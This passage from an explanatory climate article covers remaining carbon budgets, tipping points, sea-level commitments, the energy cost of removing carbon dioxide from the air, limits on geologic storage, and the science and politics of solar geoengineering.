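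Two effects also roughly cancel when carbon dioxide emissions stop. The deep ocean has not finished warming, so the surface would keep warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air stayed the same. But the ocean would also keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which would weaken the greenhouse effect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) expects the temperature to stay roughly level for decades after emissions stop, probably within 0.3 °C either way.

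If people stopped emitting, past emissions would probably cause little further warming, though they would keep the planet about as warm as it is. Some talk of "locked-in" warming is therefore misleading. Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* describes a review of recent research, *10 New Insights in Climate Science*, according to which part of the future warming is already committed because heat takes about 25 years to reach a depth of 2,000 metres in the ocean. That holds if the air keeps its present composition, which would require continued emissions.

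### How large is the remaining carbon budget?

If warming depends on the total, then each temperature has a total that goes with it, and subtracting what people have already emitted gives the remaining carbon budget. Forster and colleagues calculate it for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C:

1. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24 °C over the decade 2016–2025. That leaves 0.26 °C.
2. Changes in methane, reflective particles and other factors will add about 0.10 °C, which leaves 0.16 °C for carbon dioxide.
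3. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, 0.16 °C corresponds to about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade.
4. People emitted 213 billion of those tonnes by the end of 2025. Thawing permafrost and similar feedbacks account for another 7 billion.

These rounded inputs give about 140 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. The published figure is 130 billion tonnes, a little over three years of emissions.

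The Global Carbon Budget, which came out in November, gives somewhat larger budgets, also for an even chance:

| Warming level | Remaining budget (billion tonnes of carbon dioxide) | Years at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 150 | Under 4 |
| 1.7 °C | 510 | 12 |
| 2 °C | 1,035 | 24 |

The two estimates for 1.5 °C differ by more than 20 billion tonnes, because people will have used up 43 billion of Forster and colleagues' 130 billion by the end of this year. If the Global Carbon Budget's 150 billion counts from then, the gap is about 60 billion. A difference of 0.03 °C in the estimate of past warming would be enough to produce a gap that large.

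Other uncertainties are larger. Forster and colleagues' calculation assumes that methane emissions will fall by about half between 2020 and 2050. The budget could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, depending on how well people control methane and the other non-carbon-dioxide emissions. This is more than the budget for 1.5 °C, but only a fifth of the one for 2 °C. People may already have used up the 1.5 °C budget, so it would be falsely precise to predict that it will run out in a particular month of 2029.

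The fossil-fuelled boom described earlier, in which energy use doubles in four years and again in two, would emit about 440 billion tonnes of CO₂ in six years. That is nearly three times the budget for 1.5 °C and most of the budget for 1.7 °C.

### How warm is it now?

Forster and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025 (probably between 1.1 and 1.7 °C) and is rising by 0.27 °C per decade. At that rate it will pass 1.5 °C around 2030.

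Global warming exceeded 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels in 2024, with help from El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, and reached 1.63 °C in September 2026, according to Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026). The World Meteorological Organization estimated a 75% chance that average warming for 2026–2030 will exceed 1.5 °C, as Climate Centre reports. Climate targets refer to averages over decades, so these figures do not mean that the world has missed its target yet.

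Warming has sped up partly because the air is cleaner. Ships and power stations emit less sulphur than they used to, which saves many lives but also leaves fewer particles in the air to reflect sunlight. Without the cooling from this pollution and other human influences, greenhouse gases would already have warmed the planet by more than 1.6 °C.

Earth's energy imbalance is growing too. It averaged 0.40 watts per square metre over 1976–1995 and 1.04 over 2006–2025. The average for 2013–2025 was 1.12, below the 1.36 in Zhu and Zhu's calculation. The oceans absorb over 90% of the extra heat, and their number of marine heatwave days has more than tripled since 1991 (IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), a briefing on the same study).

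### What cuts would be needed now?

The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* concludes that the world can no longer avoid overshooting 1.5 °C, meaning that warming will exceed that target before any return below it. The best path still open has only a two-in-three chance of limiting peak warming to 1.7–1.8 °C, around mid-century. Warming would then have about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100, provided people removed some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air.

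According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), this path requires greenhouse gas emissions to fall by 18% from 2025 levels by 2030 and by 45% by 2035. Current pledges, if governments kept them in full, would cut emissions by 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035.

A 45% cut in ten years means an average fall of 5.7% a year, according to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Fossil carbon dioxide emissions also fell by 5.7% in 2020, when the pandemic kept much of the world at home. This was the largest yearly fall since at least 1960, and emissions rose again soon afterwards. The new path needs a fall of that size every year for a decade, achieved through clean equipment rather than less travel.

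If countries had started cutting emissions by 5.0% a year in 2019, they would have kept the overshoot below 0.1 °C. Because they delayed, they now need faster cuts, and the overshoot would still be larger. Under current policies, warming would reach 2.8 °C by 2100, or about 2.1 °C if countries also met every pledge and net-zero target, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

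### Damage that grows with each tonne

Heat is the clearest example of damage without a global threshold. Forster and colleagues estimate that the hottest day of the year on land was on average 1.92 °C hotter in 2016–2025 than in pre-industrial times. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, warming of 2 °C would expose more than twice the share of the world's people to extreme heat that 1.5 °C would. Although that increase is steep, limiting warming to 1.6 °C would still be better than letting it reach 1.7 °C.

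Water shortages also worsen as the planet warms. People already use about 458 cubic kilometres more fresh water a year than nature can sustainably supply, according to a research review described in Down To Earth. That gap would grow by about 6% at 1.5 °C of warming and 15% at 3 °C.

Estimates of economic losses are much less certain. Eco-Business' *The world is closer than ever to climate tipping points* reports UNEP's projection that, on present trends, climate change would reduce yearly world output by 4% in 2050 and 20% by 2100. The projection leaves out tipping points and health effects, so the loss could be larger, but nobody has observed an economy in a world as hot as the one expected for 2100.

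Damage that rises gradually across the world can still be sudden for the people it affects. A sea wall built for a three-metre surge fails when the water reaches 3.1 metres, and a maize crop can fail in a single hot week. Thousands of these local failures happen at different temperatures, so total damage worldwide rises smoothly.

This kind of damage would mostly stop getting worse once emissions reached zero, but it wouldn't go away. Unless someone cooled the planet, heatwaves would remain about as frequent for centuries as they were when warming stopped.

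### Damage with a threshold

Friedman's imagined superintelligence spoke of tipping points, beyond which a change continues by itself. The Atlantic overturning circulation, the current that carries tropical heat towards Europe, shows how one could work. Near Greenland, cold salty water sinks and draws more water north. Meltwater and rain make the surface water fresher and lighter, so less of it sinks. The weaker current then carries less salt north, which makes the surface water even fresher.

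In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed more than 200 studies to estimate where such thresholds lie. Some of their results:

| System | Threshold: best estimate (range) | Time for the change to run its course |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5 °C (1.0–2.0) | About 10 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8–3.0) | 1,000–15,000 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1.0–3.0) | 500–13,000 years |
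| Abrupt thaw of permafrost | 1.5 °C (1.0–2.3) | 100–300 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C (2.0–6.0) | 50–200 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0 °C (1.4–8.0) | 15–300 years |

A newer assessment by 160 authors, published by the Global Tipping Points project in 2025, lowered the best estimate of the warming at which coral reefs tip to 1.2 °C, which the world has already passed. It also lowered the bottom of the range for the Amazon to 1.5 °C, because deforestation makes the forest easier to tip.

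The case is strongest for coral. When the sea stays about 1 °C above its usual summer maximum for several weeks, corals expel the algae that feed them, turn white and often starve. Fast-growing corals need around ten years to recover, so a reef that bleaches every five years declines. In the global bleaching event that began in 2023, more than 80% of the world's reef area went through enough heat to cause bleaching. But some reef scientists doubt that reefs share a single threshold. Peter Mumby, of the University of Queensland, argues that corals can adapt to some extent and that some reefs might survive 2 °C of global warming.

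Scientists disagree more widely about the Atlantic circulation. Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025) simulated extreme warming and large influxes of meltwater in 34 climate models, and found that winds over the Southern Ocean sustained a weaker circulation in all of them. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) followed some models past 2100 and found that the part of the circulation that warms northern Europe eventually shut down in most high-emission runs and even in some low-emission ones. The results are partly compatible, because a weakened current can keep flowing but deliver much less heat to Europe. Neither group can name a temperature at which this happens.

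Thresholds this uncertain make poor deadlines. The threshold for Greenland's ice sheet could lie below today's temperature or 1.6 °C above it. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 3.0 °C of warming, every extra tenth of a degree in that range adds about 4.5 percentage points to the chance of having crossed it, and a rise from 1.4 to 1.8 °C adds about 18 points. Although the ice sheet may have a sharp threshold, the risk as we can estimate it today rises smoothly with warming, much as heat damage does.

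UNEP's *Limiting Overshoot*, a September 2026 report, warns that the chance of irreversible change grows with both peak temperature and the time spent above a threshold (Tyndall Centre's *Limiting Overshoot*). Systems that respond slowly therefore allow some time to bring temperatures back down. Nils Bochow and colleagues (2023) simulated Greenland's ice sheet and found that even after a very high peak, most of the ice survived if warming fell below 1.5 °C within a few centuries. The sea could still rise by a metre or more in the meantime. A technology that arrived in 2080 might be in time to save most of Greenland's ice, but it could be too late for coral reefs, since a reef can die within a decade.

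### Damage that persists or only goes one way

Sea level will keep rising long after temperatures level off, because the deep ocean takes centuries to warm and expand, and glaciers take centuries to adjust. The sea is now 23 centimetres higher than in 1901. It is rising by 3.67 millimetres a year, more than twice as fast as in the late twentieth century, according to the IGCC briefing. At that pace it would rise another nine centimetres by 2050. Health Policy Watch reports that a rise of five to ten centimetres by then would double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific.

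The research review in Down To Earth estimates that if current policies last until 2050, emissions up to that date will commit the world to another 30 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2300. If they last until 2090, the committed rise grows to 80 centimetres. Following a path in line with the Paris Agreement would avoid about 60 of those 80 centimetres. Glaciers could lose up to 39% of their mass without any further warming, which alone would raise the sea by about 11 centimetres.

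Over longer periods, ice sheets contribute the most to sea level rise. The IPCC estimated in 2021 that the sea would rise 2–3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stayed at 1.5 °C, and 2–6 metres if it stayed at 2 °C. About a billion people live less than ten metres above sea level.

Permafrost holds more than one and a half times as much carbon as the air, in the frozen remains of plants. As it thaws, microbes turn some of this into carbon dioxide and methane. The IPCC's central estimate is that each degree of warming will release about 66 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100, or a year and a half of present emissions, though the true figure could be more than twice that. Jan Nitzbon and colleagues (2024) argue that permafrost has no global tipping point and thaws patch by patch as the planet warms, sometimes abruptly in one valley or hillside. This makes the sudden "methane bomb"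 that worried Schroeder seem less likely. But every patch that thaws releases carbon that plants took thousands of years to store, and refreezing the ground does not put it back.

Extinction cannot be undone. The biologist Mark Urban (2024) combined 485 studies and estimated that climate change would put about 2% of species at risk of extinction if warming reached 1.5 °C, about 5% at 2.7 °C and nearly 30% at 5.4 °C. Such forecasts are based on where species live now. Some species will move or adapt better than expected, and others will do worse because they depend on a species that disappears. For example, more than 350 species use the burrows that gopher tortoises dig, and would lose them if the threatened tortoise died out.

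Climate change seems to have driven at least one mammal species extinct already. The Bramble Cay melomys, a small brown rodent, lived only on one low island off northern Australia. As the sea rose, storm surges destroyed most of the plants it ate, and nobody has seen one since 2009.

### Does thermodynamics make the damage irreversible?

Schroeder and Friedman both argued from thermodynamics that later technology could never repair some damage. But the second law forbids a fall in entropy only in isolated systems, and Earth exchanges energy with space. Sunlight comes from a surface at about 5,800 K, and Earth radiates the same amount of energy to space at an average of about 255 K. Dividing energy by temperature gives the entropy it carries, so each joule leaves with more than 20 times as much entropy as it arrived with. This export of entropy lets plants build wood from dilute carbon dioxide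 without breaking the second law.

The laws of thermodynamics would allow Greenland's ice sheet to be refrozen even if it had all melted. Freezing that much water, about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, would require removing 9 × 10²³ joules of heat. An ideal freezer working between 0 °C and surroundings at 15 °C could do this with about 5 × 10²² joules of work, and pumping the water an average of one kilometre uphill would take half as much again. The total is about 120 years of the world's present energy use, or the energy Earth intercepts from the Sun in five days.

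The energy to refreeze Greenland's ice exists, but the equipment to do it on that scale does not. Snowfall could rebuild the ice sheet if the climate were cold enough. Roughly 700 billion tonnes of snow fall on Greenland each year, so this would take nearly 4,000 years even if none melted or slid into the sea. It would actually take longer, because bare ground is lower than the top of an ice sheet, and the air there is warmer. The loss is irreversible in practice because the ice can't be replaced quickly. A vastly larger economy could perhaps replace it faster, but only after the coasts had flooded.

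Much of the other damage is easier to reverse. Methane leaves the air in about a decade. Heatwaves would become rarer within years if the planet cooled. Forster and colleagues note that after a small overshoot, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide seems to cool the planet about as much as emitting a tonne warms it, but that in some models this symmetry weakens after larger overshoots.

Energy can't replace information that no longer exists. Mountain glaciers contain layers of dust and trapped air that record thousands of years of climate, and meltwater washing through these layers destroys the record. Fresh snow could rebuild the glacier, but it wouldn't restore the record. A species holds much more information, in its genes and sometimes in learned behaviour such as migration routes.

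Better technology can recover some of what extinction destroys, if someone has kept samples. In 2025 the company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had recreated the dire wolf, which died out more than 10,000 years ago. It had read the animal's genome from a tooth and a skull, then made 20 edits to the genes of grey wolves. Most outside biologists called the pups modified grey wolves. A superintelligence could presumably make many more edits, but most species that go extinct are insects and other small creatures that scientists haven't named or sequenced.

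Deaths cannot be undone either. Heat killed more than 60,000 people in Europe in the summer of 2022, and anything invented in 2040 will come too late for them and for those who die in heatwaves before then.

### What does it cost to pass 1.5 °C?

Governments negotiated the 1.5 °C limit as part of the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which they promised to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C (Hindustan Times, *Emissions didn't spike in 2025*, 2026). Small island states had fought for 1.5 °C because they expected to lose land at 2 °C. Later research supported them by showing how much worse 2 °C would be, but it found no special danger at 1.5 °C itself. Warming now increases by about 0.002 °C a month, so at this rate people will not feel a difference in the month it passes 1.5 °C.

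Coral reefs and some island communities are already in serious trouble below 1.5 °C of warming, so staying under that limit does not guarantee safety. UNEP likewise writes that exceeding 1.5 °C "does not mark a single uniform state of risk."

People who treat the limit as a point of no return may also see no reason to cut emissions once they believe it has been passed. The research institute Climate Analytics raises a similar concern about *Limiting Overshoot* in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), criticizing the report for barely mentioning a phase-out of fossil fuels.

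Emissions continue to add warming after the world exceeds a carbon budget. One more year at the 2026 rate adds 43 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 0.02 °C of warming. UNEP estimates that five more years add around 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by about 0.1 °C. The increase lasts for centuries unless someone removes the carbon dioxide. By the rough calculation for Greenland, that 0.1 °C also brings about a one in twenty chance of crossing the ice sheet's threshold, if warming has not already crossed it.

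Some of this damage would remain even if later generations brought the temperature back down. Health Policy Watch quotes one speaker as warning that "returning to 1.5ºC doesn't mean we return to the same world we left". The sea would be higher and some reefs would be rubble. If governments let emissions continue for five more years, cutting faster afterwards can't reverse those losses, but it would still prevent the next tenth of a degree of warming.

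## Could later technology cool the planet again?

People could cool the planet in two ways. Carbon dioxide removal would take away the main cause of the warming, but undoing even 0.1 °C with today's machines would require as much energy as the world uses in two and a half years. Solar geoengineering, reflecting a little more sunlight back to space, could work within about a year and cost much less. However, people would have to keep doing it for as long as the carbon dioxide stayed in the air. Both methods could prevent much later damage, but neither would bring back extinct species or quickly lower sea levels.

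### The least energy that carbon dioxide removal needs

Taylor, Marston and colleagues (2025), in *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Removal*, a report for the American Physical Society, use the second law of thermodynamics to derive the least work needed to separate carbon dioxide from air:

1. Carbon dioxide mixed into air at concentration c has more entropy than the pure gas, because each molecule could be in many more places. The difference is R ln(1/c) per mole, where R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin) and a mole of carbon dioxide weighs 44 grams.
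2. Separating the gas removes that entropy, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much.
3. Passing that entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes at least RT ln(1/c) of work.

At 25 °C (298 K) and the 427.7 parts per million that CSIRO gives for 2026, this comes to 8.314 × 298 × 7.76, or about 19,200 joules per mole (0.44 gigajoules per tonne). The reasoning is close to Landauer's, because sorting molecules and erasing a bit both reduce the number of states a system could be in.

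Dilution matters less than one might expect because the minimum work depends on the logarithm of the concentration. The gas in a coal plant's chimney is roughly 12% carbon dioxide, about 280 times the concentration in air, but capturing a tonne from it still takes at least about a quarter as much work as capturing a tonne from air. If removal brought the air back to the pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million, the minimum work per tonne would be only about 5% higher than it is today.

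### What real machines use

Direct air capture plants blow air over a chemical that binds carbon dioxide, then usually heat the chemical to release the gas so that the chemical can be reused. *Solar Air-to-Fuel Technologies for a Circular Carbon Economy* puts their energy use at 5 to 9 gigajoules per tonne of carbon dioxide, which is 11 to 20 times the thermodynamic minimum.

The gap is smaller than it looks, because much of that energy is low-temperature heat. Suppose a plant uses 7 gigajoules per tonne, of which 5.6 is heat at 100 °C. On a 15 °C day, an ideal engine could turn only 23% of that heat into work, so the plant uses the equivalent of 2.7 gigajoules of work, about six times the minimum. Counting energy this way, Taylor and colleagues find that existing and planned plants need three to ten times the minimum. Compressing the gas for storage takes at least another 0.25 gigajoules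 per tonne.

Capturing carbon dioxide from the air takes so much energy in large part because it has to be done quickly. To catch such a dilute gas quickly, the chemical has to bind it tightly, and the plant then needs energy to separate the two. Long-Innes and Struchtrup (2022) analysed a Carbon Engineering design that would capture a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. They found that 252 of the 273 megawatts it needs are irreversibly lost, some of them where the air first meets the absorbing liquid.

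Audited figures from a working plant are far worse. Mammoth, which the Swiss company Climeworks opened in Iceland in 2024, has a nominal capacity of 36,000 tonnes a year, according to the carbon-removal registry Puro.earth. *Climeworks Mammoth Facility Output Audit Report* (Hardwick, Nesbitt and Hansen, 2025) found that the plant captured 442 tonnes between March and August 2025, about 2.5% of its nominal capacity for six months. It used 4,822 megawatt-hours of electricity and 12,713 of heat, or 143 gigajoules per tonne captured. Running it also caused 163 tonnes of emissions, so the net removal was less than 280 tonnes.

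*Climeworks Mammoth Facility Output Audit Report* (Hardwick and Chatterton, 2026) reports that Mammoth removed another 82 tonnes net over the next two months. Climeworks has since announced that upgrades more than doubled the plant's throughput and that the first upgraded units now run at their design rate (ESG Today, *Climeworks Doubles CO2 Capture Performance at Iceland Carbon Removal Plant*). The 143 gigajoules probably reflects a troubled start more than the method itself, but it is still a reason to be wary of estimates based on designs. Stratos, a much larger plant in Texas, was still starting up in January 2026, according to its owner, 1PointFive (2026).

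### Undoing a tenth of a degree

At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, cooling the planet by 0.1 °C means removing about 222 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Spread over 20 years, the energy needed would be:

| Energy per tonne | Total (exajoules) | Per year (exajoules) | Share of present world energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 gigajoules (minimum for separation) | 97 | 5 | Under 1% |
| 0.7 gigajoules (minimum with compression) | 155 | 8 | About 1% |
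| 7 gigajoules (typical of today's designs) | 1,550 | 78 | 12% |

Twelve per cent of the world's energy is a large but not impossible amount. The machinery would also be huge. Taylor and colleagues estimate that capturing a billion tonnes a year, with air moving at two metres a second, would require an intake 20 metres high and 1,000 kilometres long. Capturing eleven billion tonnes a year would require 11,000 kilometres of intake.

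Removing 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would only slow the warming while people were emitting 43 billion. There is also a better use for the electricity until the fossil-fuelled power stations have closed. Capturing a tonne takes seven gigajoules, or about 1,940 kilowatt-hours. Generating that much from the world's average power supply would release about 0.84 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The same amount of electricity from new solar panels could prevent about 2.1 tonnes of emissions if it replaced coal power instead.

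Jia and Kirk (2026) make energy use a central objection in *The inconvenient truth about direct air capture*. They calculate that meeting even the low end of the IPCC's mid-century removal targets by direct air capture alone would take more than half of today's global electricity, and would divert clean power from cutting emissions. They are right that cutting emissions should come first, at least with present machines. But if a capture plant used less than about 3.3 gigajoules of electricity per tonne of carbon dioxide, running it on clean power would do more good than using that power to replace an inefficient coal plant. The second law of thermodynamics allows energy use well below that level. Other removal methods could also share the work, and the electricity supply could grow.

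A much larger energy supply would allow faster removal of carbon dioxide. If an industrial explosion multiplied the world's energy use by ten, and people spent a tenth of it on removal at 7 gigajoules per tonne, they could take out about 93 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and reverse 0.5 °C of warming in 12 years. They would first have to build some 93,000 plants of Carbon Engineering's design size. If the new energy came from fusion, the waste heat of the enlarged economy would eventually warm the planet by about 0.3 °C, cancelling more than half of that cooling.

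### Crushed rock and forests

The minimum of 0.44 gigajoules applies only to processes that reuse their materials. Some rocks that form deep underground, such as those rich in the mineral olivine, give off heat when they react with carbon dioxide, so spreading them on fields avoids this limit. But the method requires mining about a tonne of rock for every tonne of gas and grinding it to grains around a hundredth of a millimetre across, because larger grains react only over geological time. Eleven billion tonnes of rock a year is more than three times the world's output of iron ore.

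Robots could probably mine and grind the rock. The effects of the dust are harder to predict, since it can carry nickel and chromium into soil and rivers, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how much carbon dioxide it has absorbed.

Plants capture carbon dioxide using sunlight, but they need a great deal of land. Ordinary crops would need 350,000 to 700,000 square kilometres to capture a billion tonnes a year. Capturing eleven billion tonnes a year would take more land than all the farms in the United States. Binder's solar film could power direct air capture of the same amount from about 62,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Latvia. Restoring forests and soils is still probably the cheapest way to start, and Taylor and colleagues cite an estimate that it could remove 3 to 10 billion tonnes a year. But a restored forest eventually stops gaining carbon, and a fire can release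 decades of stored carbon within a week.

### Where would the carbon dioxide go?

Most plans involve compressing carbon dioxide until it is as dense as a liquid and pumping it into porous rock. In *A prudent planetary limit for geologic carbon storage*, Gidden, Joshi and colleagues (2025) estimate that people can safely store about 1,460 billion tonnes in the world's sedimentary basins, with a range of 1,290 to 2,710 billion. This is almost ten times smaller than industry estimates, according to IIASA, the research institute that led the study. Using all of this space for carbon dioxide removed from the air could reverse about 0.7 °C of warming. Any fossil-fuel plants that bury their emissions would compete for the same space.

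This limit depends on a judgement about acceptable risk, because it excludes places where storage could endanger people or the environment. That is why another estimate, cited by Taylor and colleagues, is 8,000 to 55,000 billion tonnes. The limit also covers only sedimentary rock. At Mammoth, operators dissolve the gas in water and inject it into basalt, where it turns into solid minerals within about two years. Basalt could add a lot of storage capacity if the method works on a large scale.

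A reply in Imperial College London's *Energy Transition Commentary* argues that storing even 1,000 billion tonnes would be a great achievement, and that the speed of construction will be the limiting factor over the next 25 to 50 years. That is surely right for today's economy. People now store about 30 million tonnes a year, and the 0.1 °C example needs 370 times as much. In the tenfold economy, however, storage capacity would be the limiting factor, because removing 93 billion tonnes a year would reach the prudent limit in 16 years.

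### What the land and oceans give back

Land and oceans have absorbed about half of recent carbon dioxide emissions, and some of that would return to the air as the concentration there fell. Seawater would release some of the gas it had absorbed, and plants would grow a little more slowly. Removing 222 billion tonnes might therefore lower the amount in the air by only about half that.

The figure of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes already allows for this, because it compares warming with emissions rather than with the concentration in the air. Anyone planning for a particular concentration has to add it. One part per million is about 7.8 billion tonnes, so the air would hold about 610 billion tonnes less at 350 parts per million than at 428, but people might have to remove around twice that to get there.

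### How much do people remove now?

*The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) reports that people remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, almost all of it by planting and managing forests. Newer methods, including direct air capture and crushed rock, account for only about 2 million tonnes. The world emits that much from fossil fuels in less than 30 minutes. Most of the 2 million tonnes comes from turning plants into charcoal, or from burning them for energy and storing the carbon dioxide released.

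The newer methods are growing by 40% a year, about as fast as solar power has grown. At that rate they would reach 11 billion tonnes a year around 2051. Edwards and colleagues say this is still too slow for the Paris goals, which would need about 70 million tonnes by 2030. Projects running or under construction would reach about 8 million, and companies have recently built only a fifth of the capacity they planned.

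Demand is fragile too, as Microsoft has bought 82% of the removal credits from newer methods and recently adjusted the pace of its purchases. Most methods could cost more than $200 a tonne. Even at $100, removing 222 billion tonnes would cost $22 trillion, though a robot workforce might greatly reduce that.

### What reverses when the temperature falls?

Suppose people pay for removal on this scale and the temperature starts to fall. In *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2024) examined how a world that passes 1.5 °C and comes back differs from one that never passes it. They ran a simple climate model 2,237 times on a single emissions path, with different assumptions about how strongly the climate responds. On this path, emissions reach net zero around 2060, and warming most likely peaks near 1.5 °C.

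In the middle half of the runs, returning to 1.5 °C by 2100 required removing between zero and 400 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide than people emitted, and some runs required far more. If the climate turns out to be more sensitive than expected, a plan based on the most likely outcome could leave people without enough removal capacity. Schleussner and colleagues recommend building capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes as insurance, but they doubt that people can build that much, so they prioritize cutting emissions faster.

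Average temperature would fall fairly directly, which would prevent many heatwaves. Regional climates would change less evenly. In one of two detailed models, northern Europe and the North Atlantic did not follow the rest of the planet. They cooled for a time as the Atlantic circulation weakened, then warmed again as it recovered. In the other model the pattern was weaker, but the circulation still took about a century to recover. Neither simulation included extra meltwater from Greenland, which might prevent the recovery.

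The sea would continue to rise. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that each century spent above 1.5 °C adds about 40 centimetres to sea level in 2300, on top of about 80 centimetres of rise that would happen anyway. Thawing permafrost and warming peat would add only about 0.02 °C per century of overshoot.

Lilian Schuster and colleagues (2025) found a similar delay in glaciers. They simulated a world that warms to 3 °C and returns to 1.5 °C by 2300. In 2500, its glaciers were still about 11% smaller than in a world that had stayed at 1.5 °C. Where the glaciers did regrow, people downstream could have less river water for decades or centuries, because snow that would have melted was turning into ice.

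Even so, cooling late is much better than not cooling. A slow decline of 0.03–0.04 °C per decade after the peak would avoid about 40 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2300, compared with holding the temperature steady. Cooling that began in 2070 could still save some towns from the sea. But it would do little for anyone deciding today how high to build a sea wall. Schleussner and colleagues note that most climate adaptation plans look ahead 30 years or less, so planners have to prepare for the peak.

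### Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight

Solar geoengineering could lower that peak. The best-studied method is to release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, in the stratosphere, where it turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid within weeks. Winds spread the droplets around the globe, and they reflect some sunlight. They last for a year or more at that height, whereas rain would wash them out of the lower air in about a week. Reflecting 0.5% of the sunlight that Earth now absorbs would eventually cool the planet by about 1 °C.

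A volcano has shown that the basic mechanism works. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, threw about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. Early the next year a NASA team led by James Hansen forecast that the planet would cool by about half a degree by late 1992, and it did. The effect faded over the next two years. But a single eruption is an imperfect guide to a permanent programme. If aircraft kept adding sulphur, the droplets it forms would grow larger, so they would reflect less light per tonne and fall sooner.

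Using aircraft to spray aerosols into the stratosphere would cost little by the standards of climate policy. Wake Smith (2020) estimated about $18 billion a year for each degree Celsius of cooling. Removing enough carbon dioxide to cool the planet by 1 °C would cost over $200 trillion at $100 a tonne, but this would be a one-time cost.

No existing aircraft can carry heavy loads to 20 kilometres. Alistair Duffey and colleagues (2025) found that modified airliners could instead release sulphur dioxide at 13 kilometres near the poles, where the stratosphere begins lower down. In their simulation, releasing 12 million tonnes a year cooled the planet by 0.6 °C. This took about three times as much sulphur as high-altitude aircraft would need for the same cooling, because the droplets fell out of the stratosphere sooner.

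### What reflecting sunlight would not fix

Carbon dioxide would still dissolve in the sea and form an acid. Taylor and colleagues report that the pH of surface water has fallen from around 8.1 to 8.05 in 30 years, which means about 12% more hydrogen ions. More acidic water makes it harder for corals and shellfish to build their skeletons, so it would still harm a reef that particles had saved from overheating.

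Rainfall would change too, since less sunlight means less evaporation. In the year after Pinatubo erupted, rainfall over land and river flow worldwide both dropped sharply, although an El Niño contributed. The effect on rainfall would also depend heavily on where people released the particles. Jim Haywood and colleagues (2013) found that three of the four driest summers in the Sahel between 1900 and 2010 followed large eruptions in the northern hemisphere, which cooled the north and pushed the tropical rains south. A government that cooled only its own hemisphere could therefore cause a famine on another continent.

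A moderate programme spread over both hemispheres looks safer. Peter Irvine and colleagues (2019) simulated halving the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, and found that changes in water availability or extreme rain got worse on less than 0.5% of ice-free land. Their model dimmed the Sun rather than adding particles, so it left out side effects such as damage to the ozone layer. Jonathan Proctor and colleagues (2018) used data from Pinatubo and an earlier eruption to estimate that the loss of direct sunlight would cancel most of the benefit of cooler weather for crops.

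The most distinctive danger is that the flights might stop. If particles were offsetting 1 °C of warming and the flights ended for good, most of that warming would return within a decade or two. That is several times faster than the planet is warming now, and many species could not move or adapt in time. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine (2018) argue that a sudden stop is unlikely, because the droplets would stay in the air for months and several countries could keep spare aircraft ready. They may well be right about any one crisis, but the arrangement would have to survive every war and change of government for as long as the carbon dioxide remained. Schleussner and colleagues warn that a programme meant only to lower the peak of an overshoot could last for centuries.

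How long solar geoengineering lasted would depend on how fast people removed carbon dioxide. If the particles offset 0.5 °C of warming and people removed 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, they could stop the flights after about a century. In the tenfold economy, they could stop after 12 years. Abundant clean energy would make solar geoengineering considerably safer by giving people a way to end it.

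### Research, companies and rules in 2025 and 2026

Most research so far has used computer models, partly because outdoor experiments attract strong opposition. Harvard University cancelled the best-known one in 2024 before releasing any particles. In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research into cooling the planet. The programme includes a few small outdoor tests, one of which would use a balloon to expose samples of mineral dust to the stratosphere and then bring them back.

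Companies have acted without a consensus. The American start-up Make Sunsets releases sulphur dioxide from balloons and sells "cooling credits". The amounts are far too small to affect the climate, but after the company launched balloons in Mexico, the government there announced plans to ban the practice. In April 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded details of the company's flights.

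A more serious venture, the American-Israeli company Stardust Solutions, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particle, which it describes as safer than sulphur. It planned tests inside a high-flying aircraft from 2026 and says it will deploy the particle only at the request of governments. Patents and investors are an awkward fit for a technology that would affect everyone's weather, because the company earns money only if a government decides to use it.

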